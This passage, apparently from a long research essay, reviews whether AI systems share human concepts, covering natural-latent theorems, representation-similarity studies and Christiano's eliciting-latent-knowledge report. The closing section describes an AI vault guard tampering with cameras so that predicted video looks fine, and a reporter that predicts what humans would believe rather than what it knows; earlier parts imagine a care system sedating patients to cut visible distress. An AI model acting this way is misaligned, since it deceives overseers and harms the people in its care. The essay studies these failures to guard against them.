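Alice and Bob must also split the data into the same two parts, because different splits can produce different concepts. Suppose the data are readings from two patients on two days. If we divide them by day, the parts share whatever lasts in each patient from one day to the next, such as a chronic illness. If we divide them by patient, the parts share whatever affects both patients on the same day, such as a heatwave. A nurse who thinks in terms of patients and a system that thinks in terms of days could make identical predictions, but the theorem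 would not establish a link between their concepts.

The size of the parts matters too. Wentworth and Lorell discuss 1,000 rolls of a loaded die. If each roll is a separate part, you can estimate the bias from any 999 of them, but you learn very little from a single roll. The error in their bound also grows with the number of parts. If the parts are instead the first 500 rolls and the last 500, either half gives a good estimate and the bound is much tighter. Choosing a division therefore takes some skill, and two learners have to make compatible choices.

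### Whether there is anything to share

Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if something computable from $X_1$ always equals something computable from $X_2$, and this common value accounts for the whole connection between them. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) shows how easily noise can prevent this. If $X_1$ is a random bit and $X_2$ is an exact copy, the bit itself is a natural latent and carries one full bit of information. If the copy is replaced with an unrelated random bit 1% of the time, the two variables still have 0.955 bits of mutual information, but the information that can be computed from either variable with certain agreement falls from one bit to zero.

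Explaining a noisy correlation also takes more information than the two variables share. If the copy is wrong 10% of the time, the two bits share 0.531 bits of information, but the simplest variable that mediates between them needs 0.873 bits. An exact natural latent exists only if three amounts of information are equal: the amount both sides can extract, the amount they share statistically, and the amount needed to explain what they share.

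A sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), works out how close to natural a latent over noisy data can be. Imagine that Alice and Bob watch the same room through cameras in opposite corners. Let $R_1$ be what Alice's feed still adds about the latent once you have seen Bob's, and let $R_2$ be what Bob's adds once you have seen Alice's. Let $M$ be the connection between the feeds that the latent fails to explain. Writing $I$ for the number of bits that one thing tells you about another, we have

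$$R_1 + R_2 = I(\Lambda; X_1, X_2) - I(X_1; X_2) + M.$$

So for any data, any part of a concept that you cannot read from a single feed is either information beyond what the feeds share or a connection left unexplained. For two quantities with a joint normal distribution and correlation $\rho$ (between 0 and 1), the best latent with $M = 0$ has $R_1 = R_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + \rho)$. This value approaches half a bit as the quantities become more alike, and drops to zero only when they are identical. Allowing some error of both kinds reduces the larger of the two to about a fifth of a bit, but no further.

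The sequel rightly concludes that two observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept, but the difference matters only if it affects a decision. If Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls of the same die, each lacks about half a bit of information about its bias, however long the runs are. That half bit is the extra precision Alice would get by doubling her sample, and after a million rolls she would hardly need it.

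### What depends on the observer

The theorem's conclusions are relative to particular data and to someone's beliefs about them. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* points out that aliens might arrive without any of our concepts, even if those concepts are natural latents on Earth, and could acquire them only by observing Earth with senses similar to ours. Language models have observed mostly human-written text and very little of the physical world directly. They may therefore have learned the natural latents of human writing about pain, for example, and not those of the hospital wards where people experience it.

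The concepts a mind forms may also depend on its senses and needs. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* mentions studies in which people sorted objects mainly by shape, while dogs relied more on size and texture. Martín Soto made the general objection in a 2024 conversation with Wentworth, which he published as *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*. He argued that pressure seems a natural way to describe a gas because we care about large-scale patterns, and that someone who cared about the exact position of one particle would have no use for it. Wentworth replied that pressure, temperature and volume would still summarise everything in the gas's earlier state that helps predict where the particle will be much later. This is a good answer for gases, where chaos wipes out all the other information. It is less clear that it holds for a hospital ward, where many details of one day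 still matter the next.

Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed an earlier version of the theory in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023). They separated the claim that different minds learn the same abstractions from the claim that those abstractions consist of redundant information, and argued that the theorems of the time did not establish the first. They also wanted more precision and more experiments. The 2025 theorem is precise, but it doesn't fill the main gap they identified, because it assumes that a learner has a natural latent and doesn't show that learners will have one.

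Another worry is that the theory assumes what it sets out to explain. A commenter under *Natural Latents: The Concepts* objects that it begins with "dogs are things" and works backwards. Thermodynamics began with the observation that heat moves things, and reached its central concepts only after a long investigation. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, published in June 2026, reports a lot of hand-waving in the step from mathematics to examples, even for gases and dogs, and aims to construct the latents slowly enough to check them. For friendship or goodness, nobody seems to have said what $X_1$ and $X_2$ would be. The examples may be thin partly because few people work on the subject. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, estimates the equivalent of one to ten people working on it full time.

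### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) is a rival account of why learners might agree. Eisenstat treats forming concepts as something like organising a filing cabinet. A reasoner has to store its data in separate files so that it can later answer questions about any part of it while reading as little as possible.

Suppose the data are the records of three patients. Whatever all three have in common goes into one file, whatever only two of them share goes into a file for that pair, and each patient has a private file for the rest. In a perfect system, you could recover the records of any group of patients by opening the files that concern them, without reading more bits than those records contain. Eisenstat proves, roughly, that if two filing systems come close to this ideal, the contents of their files must correspond.

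This has an advantage over natural latents because it doesn't rely on a single variable to connect everything. It can have one concept for what two patients share and another for what all three share, and it gives a reason for storing them separately. But noise is still a problem. With only two parts, a perfect filing system would need an exact natural latent, which is a shared file that you could reconstruct from either part and that explained their whole connection.

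### How alien an AI's concepts will be

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that he disagrees with Yudkowsky about AI mostly because Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Yudkowsky had written that an AI does not think with our concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

Wentworth thinks that if this is right, a 99% chance of catastrophe is a reasonable estimate. Nobody could reliably get a powerful AI to follow instructions, because the meanings of the words could not be translated faithfully into its ontology. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would apply its own concept of "human", and might replace us with something that fitted the concept and used fewer resources. Wentworth thinks there is perhaps a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

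He admits that this is the extreme case. He thinks a more realistic worry is that a faithful translation exists but is very long, so designers would have to be very precise to get it into the system. His theorem with Lorell doesn't help with this, because it guarantees that a function exists but doesn't limit how complicated it is. For example, Bob's latent could be an encrypted copy of all his data. It would mediate, and it would determine Alice's latent, but nobody without the key could calculate hers from it.

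Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than Wentworth's summary of his view. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects AI and human concepts to differ more when they concern actions, and much more when they are reflective, meaning that their boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. His example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". An AI may have nothing like effort, and might instead sort problems by which of seven methods solves them. Others in the discussion offered "appealing" as another reflective concept, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as non-reflective ones. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

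One commenter answered that an AI has to predict people, whose behaviour depends on their internal workings. If treating humans as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them, the AI will have a variable for those goals, whether or not it shares them. It might even represent what people would want after more thought. Knowing the right answer to a problem helps us predict students' mistakes, and knowing what people are trying to describe could likewise help an AI predict their confused attempts to describe their ideals. The commenter saw no reason to expect the AI to adopt these values as its own.

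Another objection is that a thoroughly alien ontology would handicap an AI. An AI that could not translate our concepts could not learn about electrons from our books, so it would have to rebuild science from scratch, and it would be bad at manipulating us. This objection counts against the extreme version that Wentworth described, but not against Yudkowsky's version, in which the AI shares our concept of an electron but lacks our concept of what is easy to understand.

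I think the commenter who appealed to prediction has the better of the argument about whether an AI will represent human values at all.

Yudkowsky's examples show that an AI may not describe itself in our terms, but the care system has to describe patients, whose pain is part of the system's environment. Yudkowsky also guessed that more of the disagreement came from his doubt that current training methods can point an AI in any direction its builders intend. Wentworth replied that he shares this doubt and that his hopes don't depend on such training.

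### What follows for pain and honesty

The theorem's guarantee applies to a value concept only if we can determine it from each of two sets of observations separately. A single monitor reading is far from enough to determine whether a patient is in pain. Suppose half the patients are in pain and, as before, the monitor shows "calm" for 95% of patients without pain and 20% of patients in pain. One reading then leaves about 0.52 bits of uncertainty about whether the patient is in pain. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two such readings with independent errors. Pain mediates between them perfectly, but the theorem guarantees only that the care system's latent leaves at most $2 \times 0.52 = 1.04$ bits of uncertainty about pain. This bound is uninformative because a yes-or-no question has at most one bit of uncertainty.

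With ten readings in each group, either group leaves only about 0.005 bits of uncertainty, and the bound falls to about 0.01. If a system then predicted the readings as we do and could explain why the two groups agree, we could in principle recover pain from one of its variables.

But this works only if the errors are independent. A muscle relaxant makes every reading wrong at once. If patients sometimes receive one, both groups of readings show whether the body is reacting but not whether the patient is suffering, so the natural latent is the bodily reaction. A commenter under *Natural Latents* wrote that the remaining challenge is that people often care about things that typical sensors do not come close to determining.

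We could choose better observations, such as what the patient says an hour after the relaxant wears off and what they say the next day. Each report would usually reveal whether the patient had been in pain. Strictly, though, both reports reflect what the patient remembers, and a patient given a sedative that prevents memories from forming could be in pain and not remember it. Each improvement in the data brings the shared concept closer to the one we care about, but a system with access to enough drugs may still find a case where the two differ.

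It is hard even to say which observations to use for honesty. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* asks whether it is dishonest to set a trap that makes ants carry poison home as food. Most of us would say no, because we don't regard ants as creatures we communicate with. The commenter worries that a superintelligent AI might see us the same way. If so, it could perfectly predict which statements people call dishonest, and so share our concept in the theorem's sense, but still have its own concept of honesty that doesn't apply to anything it says to us.

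## How similar AI and human representations are when measured

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to minds that make identical predictions, which no two trained networks do. But researchers can give two networks the same inputs and measure how similarly the networks represent them, or give a network and a group of people the same task and compare their answers. If a capable system's model contains concepts that match ours, which is the second step of the five-step argument, these comparisons should find a good deal of agreement.

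### What the scores compare

Two networks seldom have the same number of units, and unit 40 in one has nothing to do with unit 40 in the other. Researchers therefore compare how each network relates the inputs to one another. A network $f$ turns each input $x_i$ into a list of activations $f(x_i)$, called a vector or an embedding. The similarity of two inputs is the inner product of their vectors:

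$$K(i,j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle.$$

Suppose networks $A$ and $B$ both process the records of the same $n$ patients. Nearest-neighbour overlap takes each patient $i$, lists the $k$ other patients most similar to $i$ according to each network, and counts the names that appear on both lists:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

If two of the ten names usually match, the overlap is 0.2. Unrelated networks would score about $k/(n-1)$. The measure ignores distances, so two networks can have the same nearest neighbors but place them at different distances. It also becomes stricter as $n$ grows. On a ward of 20, the nearest match to a burns patient might be anyone with a wound, but among a million patients it would be someone with almost the same burn.

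Other measures use the whole table of similarities. Representational similarity analysis ranks all the pairs of patients in each table from most to least alike, and correlates the two rankings. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) first centres both tables, $K$ and $L$, and then computes

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

CKA equals 1 if the tables are the same up to scale, but a few large differences between inputs can dominate it. If both networks put surgical patients far from medical ones, the score will be high even if they arrange the patients within each group differently.

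Researchers can also use odd-one-out judgements to measure people's representations. A participant sees a dog, a wolf and a chair, and picks the one that doesn't belong. Picking the chair suggests that the dog and the wolf are the most similar pair, and from many such choices researchers can work out a vector for each object. They can put the same questions to an AI system, but this only compares answers. A system that has learned how people talk about similarity may answer as people do without using those similarities for anything else.

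Researchers can also look for individual concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a set of features and rebuilds each activation vector from as few of them as possible. They usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it most strongly, so the name may be wrong for inputs they didn't examine. One human concept may also be spread over many features.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

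*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In the hypothesis, pictures and sentences correspond to the shadows, and networks trained on either should come to represent the reality that produces them.

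Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks arranged photographs in similar ways, while weaker models varied more. They then showed pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and gave the captions to language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the vision models represented as similar. The highest overlap was 0.16, which means that on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours matched. They left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement.

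"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models' representations to converge. Few representations are good for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about an idealised world of separate events. A camera turns each event into a picture and a writer turns it into a sentence, and neither loses any information. Suppose a network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. With enough data, the similarity it gives to observations $a$ and $b$ approaches, up to a constant,

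$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

For example, if burns appear in 1% of scenes, bandages in 2%, and both in 0.5%, they occur together 25 times as often as they would by chance, so their similarity is $\ln 25$, or about 3.2. Each event has exactly one picture and one sentence, so these frequencies are the same in text as in pictures, and a network trained on text learns the same similarity.

Real pictures and sentences lose information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not capture a total solar eclipse. They suggest that the representations of two networks can match only as far as their inputs share information.

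### How much agreement is left after correction

Some of the agreement came from how researchers calculated the scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two sources of inflation. Width inflates scores because two unrelated networks will show some accidental correlations on any finite sample, and wider networks have more units that can correlate. If the networks have $d_x$ and $d_y$ independent, standardised units and process $n$ inputs, their squared covariances add up to $d_x d_y/(n-1)$ on average, rather than the ideal zero. Depth inflates scores because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 24 and 32 layers offer 768 chances of a lucky match, and deeper networks offer more.

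To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one, then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score $s$ then becomes $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if it is below the threshold. For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.29.

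Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between items or the overall arrangement.

That conclusion about the overall arrangement may be too strong, because a correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a weaker one. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend, and they regard global convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures also compare different things, so the contrast is not simply between local and global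 agreement.

Using more data, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found a problem specific to the neighbour result in *Back into Plato's Cave*. Huh and colleagues had used only 1,024 pictures. In a collection that small, two networks may match an item to the same neighbour because nothing better is available. With more pictures, a vision model might match a photograph of a car to one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photograph's caption to the caption for another car of the same make.

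Koepke and colleagues kept $k$ at 10 and enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve pictures. The measure still worked in the larger collections, where pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When they let $k$ grow to 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language held steady, so the networks agree about broad categories. Better language models also stopped tending to agree more with vision models at a million pictures with $k$ at 10, but the trend returned when $k$ was 1% of the collection.

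Longer captions did not remove the disagreement over finer detail. The researchers tested captions of up to 500 words, and agreement stopped improving at between 100 and 250 words. By then CKA had reached 83–92% of the level that two vision models reach with each other, but the rank correlation over all pairs had reached only 51–58%. The rank correlation was higher for pictures within a single category, at 77–85% of that level, so the networks don't simply agree on coarse structure and disagree on detail. Still, the two kinds of network clearly organise much of the detail differently, although each kind is consistent in how it does so.

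### Moving a concept from one network to another

Two networks with low overlap may still have representations that can be translated into each other. In 2025 Jha and colleagues learned to translate between the embeddings of different text models without any matched pairs of examples. One constraint is that translating a vector into the other space and back should return the original. Many wrong translations also satisfy this, so the method succeeds only if the two spaces have similar shapes. *Representing Beauty* (2025) describes the result as a strong form of the Platonic hypothesis, because translation requires more than agreement about neighbours. The result may not extend to other kinds of data, and Koepke and colleagues caution that such translation results come from restricted settings.

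Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether networks also use their representations in similar ways. For each word, they found the small change to a network's activations that would most increase its tendency to produce that word. If the matrix $J$ gives the average effect of a middle layer on the final one, and $u$ holds the final weights for the word, the change lies along the vector

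$$v = J^{\top} u.$$

They then fitted a rotation on 1,446 words to turn one network's word vectors into another's, and tested it on other words. In one test, they took the vector for "elephant" minus the vector for "dog" from a text-only language model, rotated it, and added it to a second model's activations for one half of a picture of two dogs. The second model, which handles both images and text, then identified an elephant in that half and a dog in the other. Across many such tests with four source models, it identified the new object only in the altered half 92% of the time. Without the added vector, this happened in 0.05% of tests.

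The model that received these vectors had learned from pictures paired with text, so Murphy and Brostow also tested 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. A rotated vector from a language model raised the odds of the intended category about twentyfold. On a logarithmic scale, that is only 23% of the increase from the classifier's own vector. About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories. So a vector for "beagle" would carry over more of what beagles share with other dogs than of what distinguishes them, which is roughly what we would expect from the overlap scores.

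### Comparing AI systems with people

Agreement between networks supports the second step only if people agree with them too. Du and colleagues compared networks with people in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025). They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 everyday objects from a language model and a model that also processes images. From these they worked out 66 dimensions along which the objects differed. Most were easy for people to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food. The dimensions also corresponded to patterns of activity in parts of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places.

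This is good evidence that the models' answers reflect distinctions people make among ordinary objects. It doesn't show that the models use the same dimensions when they plan, because the dimensions came from answers to one kind of question. The results also cover only objects, such as hammers, that have a stable appearance and an agreed name. They leave out most of what people care about, including pain, which has no appearance of its own, and fairness, which has no agreed boundary.

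People organise objects in levels. They see two dogs as more alike than a dog and a fish, and a dog and a fish as more alike than either is to a lorry. Vision models capture this hierarchy poorly, but *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) shows that retraining can partly fix the mismatch. The researchers first adjusted one model to fit human odd-one-out judgements, then used it to simulate a much larger set of judgements and trained other models on these. The retrained models agreed better with new human judgements, both within categories and between them. They also did better when they had to learn from few examples or handle unfamiliar kinds of image.

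The improvement is encouraging because it suggests that human similarity judgements contain information a model can use. But it also suggests that the original models didn't fully share our concepts, since otherwise there would have been little to correct. The method also copies people's mistakes. If nurses wrongly judged a paralysed patient to be comfortable, a care system trained on their judgements would learn to do the same.

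In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani and colleagues compared the categories language models form with human data from classic psychological experiments. Categories compress information. If you know that something is a bird, you can predict that it has feathers without remembering this separately for every species. Coarser categories need less memory but lose more detail. The models' groupings broadly matched human categories, but the models were much worse at capturing how typical a member is. People regard a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and this difference was faint in the models. By the researchers' measure, the models' categories also balanced memory against detail more efficiently than people's. Human categories keep distinctions that look statistically wasteful, perhaps because people need them to act and explain as well as to predict.

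A model can match people's average answers and still make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. The talk abstract *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, suggests that current models succeed and fail in a pattern found in no natural intelligence. Psychologists have long tested infants, animals and patients with brain injuries by looking at which mistakes they make. A similarity score averaged over cases doesn't show which mistakes a model makes.

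### Concepts people lack

An AI system might have all of our concepts plus another that changes how ours relate to each other. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects that moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. Diving into the ocean brings both closer, which the traveller can't make sense of without the concept of depth.

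To define this formally, let $Z$ be the similarity between two known concepts, and let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be their similarities to a feature that a sparse autoencoder has found. The three are "frustrated" if

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_1 S_2).$$

On the ward, visible agitation is usually correlated with pain, so $Z$ is positive. If some patients receive a muscle relaxant when they need a painkiller, a feature for paralysis would be correlated with less agitation but more pain, which would make $S_1 S_2$ negative. A nurse who had never heard of muscle relaxants would find the system's assessments of these patients contradictory.

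In simulations, a hidden concept of this kind reduced the accuracy of an interpretable classifier, which had to make its predictions from the known concepts, but not that of an unrestricted classifier. Parisini and colleagues also tested two real tasks: detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines using positive and negative sentiment, with the intensity of the sentiment as the hidden concept, and telling gulls from terns. In both, adding the hidden concept reduced frustration between the known ones. The researchers could see this effect only when they weighted each direction by its influence on the classification, not in an ordinary geometric comparison of the features.

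The evidence from real data is weak. The result was barely significant in both tasks ($p = 0.0488$), and it came from ten rounds of cross-validation, which reuse most of the same data. The researchers had also picked sets of concepts that they already knew to be in conflict. So they have shown that the measure can respond to a missing concept when we know what is missing, but not yet whether it can find one that nobody has thought of.

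Finding a feature that matches a human concept also doesn't give us separate control over that concept. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied features for sentiment, subject matter, voice and tense. Each feature typically responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread across many features. When the researchers "steered" a feature, meaning that they changed it artificially, they often altered several concepts, even under idealised conditions. The features hardly interacted with one another, so the side effects came from each feature separately.

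Designers who want to attach a goal to a system's concept of pain might find a feature that responds to pain and to nothing else they test. Changing that feature might still alter how the system represents fear or age. Most similarity measures would not detect this, because they rely on correlations between features and concepts.

Some machine concepts may have no human name. The blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* summarises an attempt by Hewitt, Geirhos, Tafjord and Kim to name such concepts. The researchers add an invented word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the vector for that word. Then they ask the model what the word means. To check the answer, they replace the invented word with the model's description and see whether the model behaves the same way.

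In an early experiment, researchers taught a model a new word using examples of very short, single-sentence answers. When they asked the model for synonyms, it suggested "lack", which they at first took for a failure. But when they asked for a "lack answer" on how to make tiramisu, the model gave a recipe in a few clipped words, including "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse tone. "Lack" also worked to some extent on a second model. Both models came from Google and may have had similar training, so this is only a hint that two models could share a meaning that people don't. The researchers don't yet know when a model's descriptions of its own concepts are reliable.

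### A shared world or shared data?

The main objection to this evidence of convergence is that the networks all learned from data that people produced. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose the categories. They photographed things of roughly human size, such as dogs and chairs, and wrote about what mattered to them. Even scientific data come from instruments that people designed to measure quantities they already considered important. Two networks may agree because each has learned how people divide up the world, and networks trained on other data, or on things of other sizes, might divide it differently. Huh and colleagues add that AI researchers often aim for human-like systems, and so may select for agreement.

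Murphy and Brostow provide the best reply so far to the objection that language models agree merely because they absorbed the same word statistics. They removed from their comparison everything they could predict from how often words occur together, and the agreement between the models' word vectors fell only from 0.78 to 0.72 on the CKA scale. If the objection were right, it should have fallen much further. The image classifiers are even better evidence. They had never processed a word, but their vectors partly carried over to language models, which suggests that the similarity comes from the objects that pictures and text both represent.

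But people had sorted the classifiers' training pictures into 1,000 categories, and those categories are human concepts. When Murphy and Brostow tested vision models that had learned without labels, the agreement in how activations affect outputs disappeared, although the activations still partly matched. Murphy and Brostow infer that this kind of agreement requires a model trained to produce meaningful outputs, but the result is equally consistent with it requiring human labels.

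Colour is a simpler case. Huh and colleagues found that arranging colours by how often they appear together in images, or by how often their names appear together in text, gives roughly the arrangement that people perceive. Some of this match must come from the physical world, because sky and grass have their colours whether or not anyone writes about them. But the arrangement people perceive also depends on the human eye, and cameras are designed to record colour in a way that suits it.

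To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to vary whether humans select the data while keeping the world it comes from the same. On the ward, they could train one set of networks on what staff chose to record, such as notes, diagnoses and photographs, and another on continuous readings from many instruments, at timescales from milliseconds to months, with no labels or human selection. Both sets should include small and large networks, with the same designs and equal amounts of data.

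The crucial cases would be those where the human records are wrong, such as paralysed patients whom staff recorded as comfortable but who later said they had been in pain. If the world drives convergence, larger networks in the second set should develop a variable that matches the patients' later reports, and should come to resemble the first set except where the staff were mistaken. If shared data drive it, networks in the first set should agree with one another and repeat the staff's mistakes, while those in the second set should settle on other categories or share none. The second set could also fail because the instruments missed the relevant information, so researchers would first have to check that the readings contain enough to predict the patients' reports. None of the studies described here included an experiment like this.

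The second step could be true under either explanation for an AI system trained mostly on human text and pictures, since a concept of pain learned from people's descriptions may still match ours. The explanations make different predictions about systems that learn mainly from their own experience, and about situations that people have never described. If agreement comes from shared data, we should expect less of it in both cases.

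### From a similarity score to a concept of pain

The measurements count against the most extreme fear about alien minds, that an AI system's model has no usable counterpart for our ordinary concepts. Networks with different designs sort common objects into broadly human categories, and some word vectors still work after researchers move them into another network. These results support the second step of the five-step argument for ordinary objects such as dogs, chairs and elephants.

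A score for a whole network is an average over many inputs, so it is much weaker evidence about any one concept. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients are in pain, and five of those 500 show no reaction because they have had a muscle relaxant. "In pain" and "visibly reacting" then agree for 995 patients. If one system tracked only pain and another tracked only visible reactions, their CKA would be 0.98. Yet a care system with the goal of reducing visible reactions would have a reason to give more patients the relaxant.

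Correcting for chance would not help, because the two concepts really are correlated. Philosophers call a version of this the disjunction problem. If an internal state responds both to dogs and to foxes at dusk, its responses alone don't settle whether it represents dogs and sometimes errs, or represents "dog or fox at dusk" and never errs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this problem against the Platonic hypothesis and suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to consider how systems use their representations in tasks. Those tasks would still have to include cases where the two concepts differ, such as foxes at dusk.

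A low score doesn't refute the second step either. The care system might represent drugs, equipment and the hospital's finances in ways no nurse would recognise, and still have one variable that tracks patients' pain exactly. To find out, researchers would have to compare that variable with patients' own reports, concentrating on patients whose pain doesn't show.

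## Telling what the AI believes from what a person would say

Suppose the care system's model does contain a variable that tracks patients' pain, even when they are paralysed. The third step of the five-step argument is to find that variable from outside. The obvious method is to ask the system whether a patient is in pain and train it to answer as nurses do. But the system could learn to match the nurses either by reporting what its own model implies about the patient or by predicting what a nurse would conclude from the visible evidence. As long as the nurses are right, its answers won't show which it is doing.

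Christiano and colleagues' 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) examines this difficulty. ELK means getting a model to report what it has inferred.

### The guarded diamond

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the test case of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes the first part of a camera's video and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video people would approve of. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

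To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account. Christiano and his co-authors therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the reporter answers honestly, people can reject a plan that loses the diamond even if they don't understand how the theft would work.

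"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first considers training the reporter on easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can always tell from the video what happened, and they label each case with the right answer. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" illustrates how this could fail by supposing that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables. Each uses the variables it can observe to work out probabilities for the others. The human's network has variables for things like diamonds and robbers, but the predictor's variables may be quite different. Real networks are messier, but a training method that works in general should also work in this simple case.

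Let $z(x)$ be the values of the predictor's variables in case $x$, and let $v(x)$ be what a human would see: the video and the list of actions. The direct translator is the reporter people want. It applies a function $f$ that converts the predictor's variables into the human's:

$$r_D(x) = f(z(x)).$$

The human simulator ignores most of the predictor's variables. It takes the predicted video and the actions, and works out what a human would conclude from them:

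$$r_H(x) = h(v(x)).$$

The labels in the training data are human conclusions, so they equal $h(v(x))$. The human is right in every training case, so $f(z(x)) = h(v(x))$. Both reporters therefore give the same answers on the training data and get the same score. They differ only in cases where the evidence would mislead a human.

Suppose again that half the patients on the ward are in pain and that the monitor makes errors at the same rates as before. A nurse who sees "calm" and doesn't know that the patient has had a muscle relaxant should put the probability of pain at about 17%. A human simulator would give the same answer, but a direct translator would report that the patient is in pain if the system's model implies it.

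Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse by favouring the human simulator. If nurses misjudge five of 1,000 training patients, a direct translator that is right about every patient is marked wrong on those five, while a human simulator that copies the nurses' mistakes is marked right on all 1,000. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, because even then the direct translator scores no better than the human simulator.

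### How the two networks can differ

Some translations are easy. The human's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. A short program could check each point until it found the diamond, then choose the matching value.

A deeper mismatch would arise if the AI described the world in terms of atoms, or even vibrating strings, while people thought about solid objects. Yudkowsky's diamond maximiser faces this kind of mismatch. Christiano and his co-authors find it a useful picture but don't think it's very likely. An AI could also use broader concepts than ours. It might predict society from principles about the spread of ideas that never mention what any individual believes or wants, even though we would ask about those beliefs and wants.

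They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the AI's variables are neither more detailed nor more general than ours, and may not look like concepts at all. Large language models already perform some calculations researchers can recognise and many they can't. If this continues, it will become harder to tell whether a model uses words to report its own conclusions or only to predict what people would write.

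### Better labels

The human simulator succeeds because every label is a judgement that a person could make from the video. One remedy is to let the person who planned the tampering supply the label. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. An operator exploits one of them, while an observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. The operator knows what happened, so a reporter that copied the observer would get the answer wrong.

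But a reporter could instead simulate a more thorough observer who checks all 100. That reporter would get every training case right and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, and people could then label harder cases. This assumes people can learn as much as the predictor does with about the same amount of computing. Training a network to predict how proteins fold, for example, might take far less computing than training one that can also explain why each protein folds that way. The predictor could then use facts that nobody had yet had time to learn.

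A more speculative proposal is to search directly for the changes to the human's network that would most improve its predictions. This might close the gap in knowledge, but the best network might no longer have a variable for "diamond". People could then predict the video very well but would still have no way to read off whether the diamond was safe.

### Penalising the wrong reporter

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, perhaps their internal workings can. Training could minimise

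$$\text{loss}(r) + \lambda \cdot \text{penalty}(r),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Both reporters have the same loss, so the one with the smaller penalty wins. Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that always favours the direct translator. They reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one plausible predictor for which it fails. One reviewer found this standard strange and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduce the risk. Christiano and his co-authors fear, however, that a method that works for AI systems of about human ability could fail soon afterwards, and leave too little time to find another.

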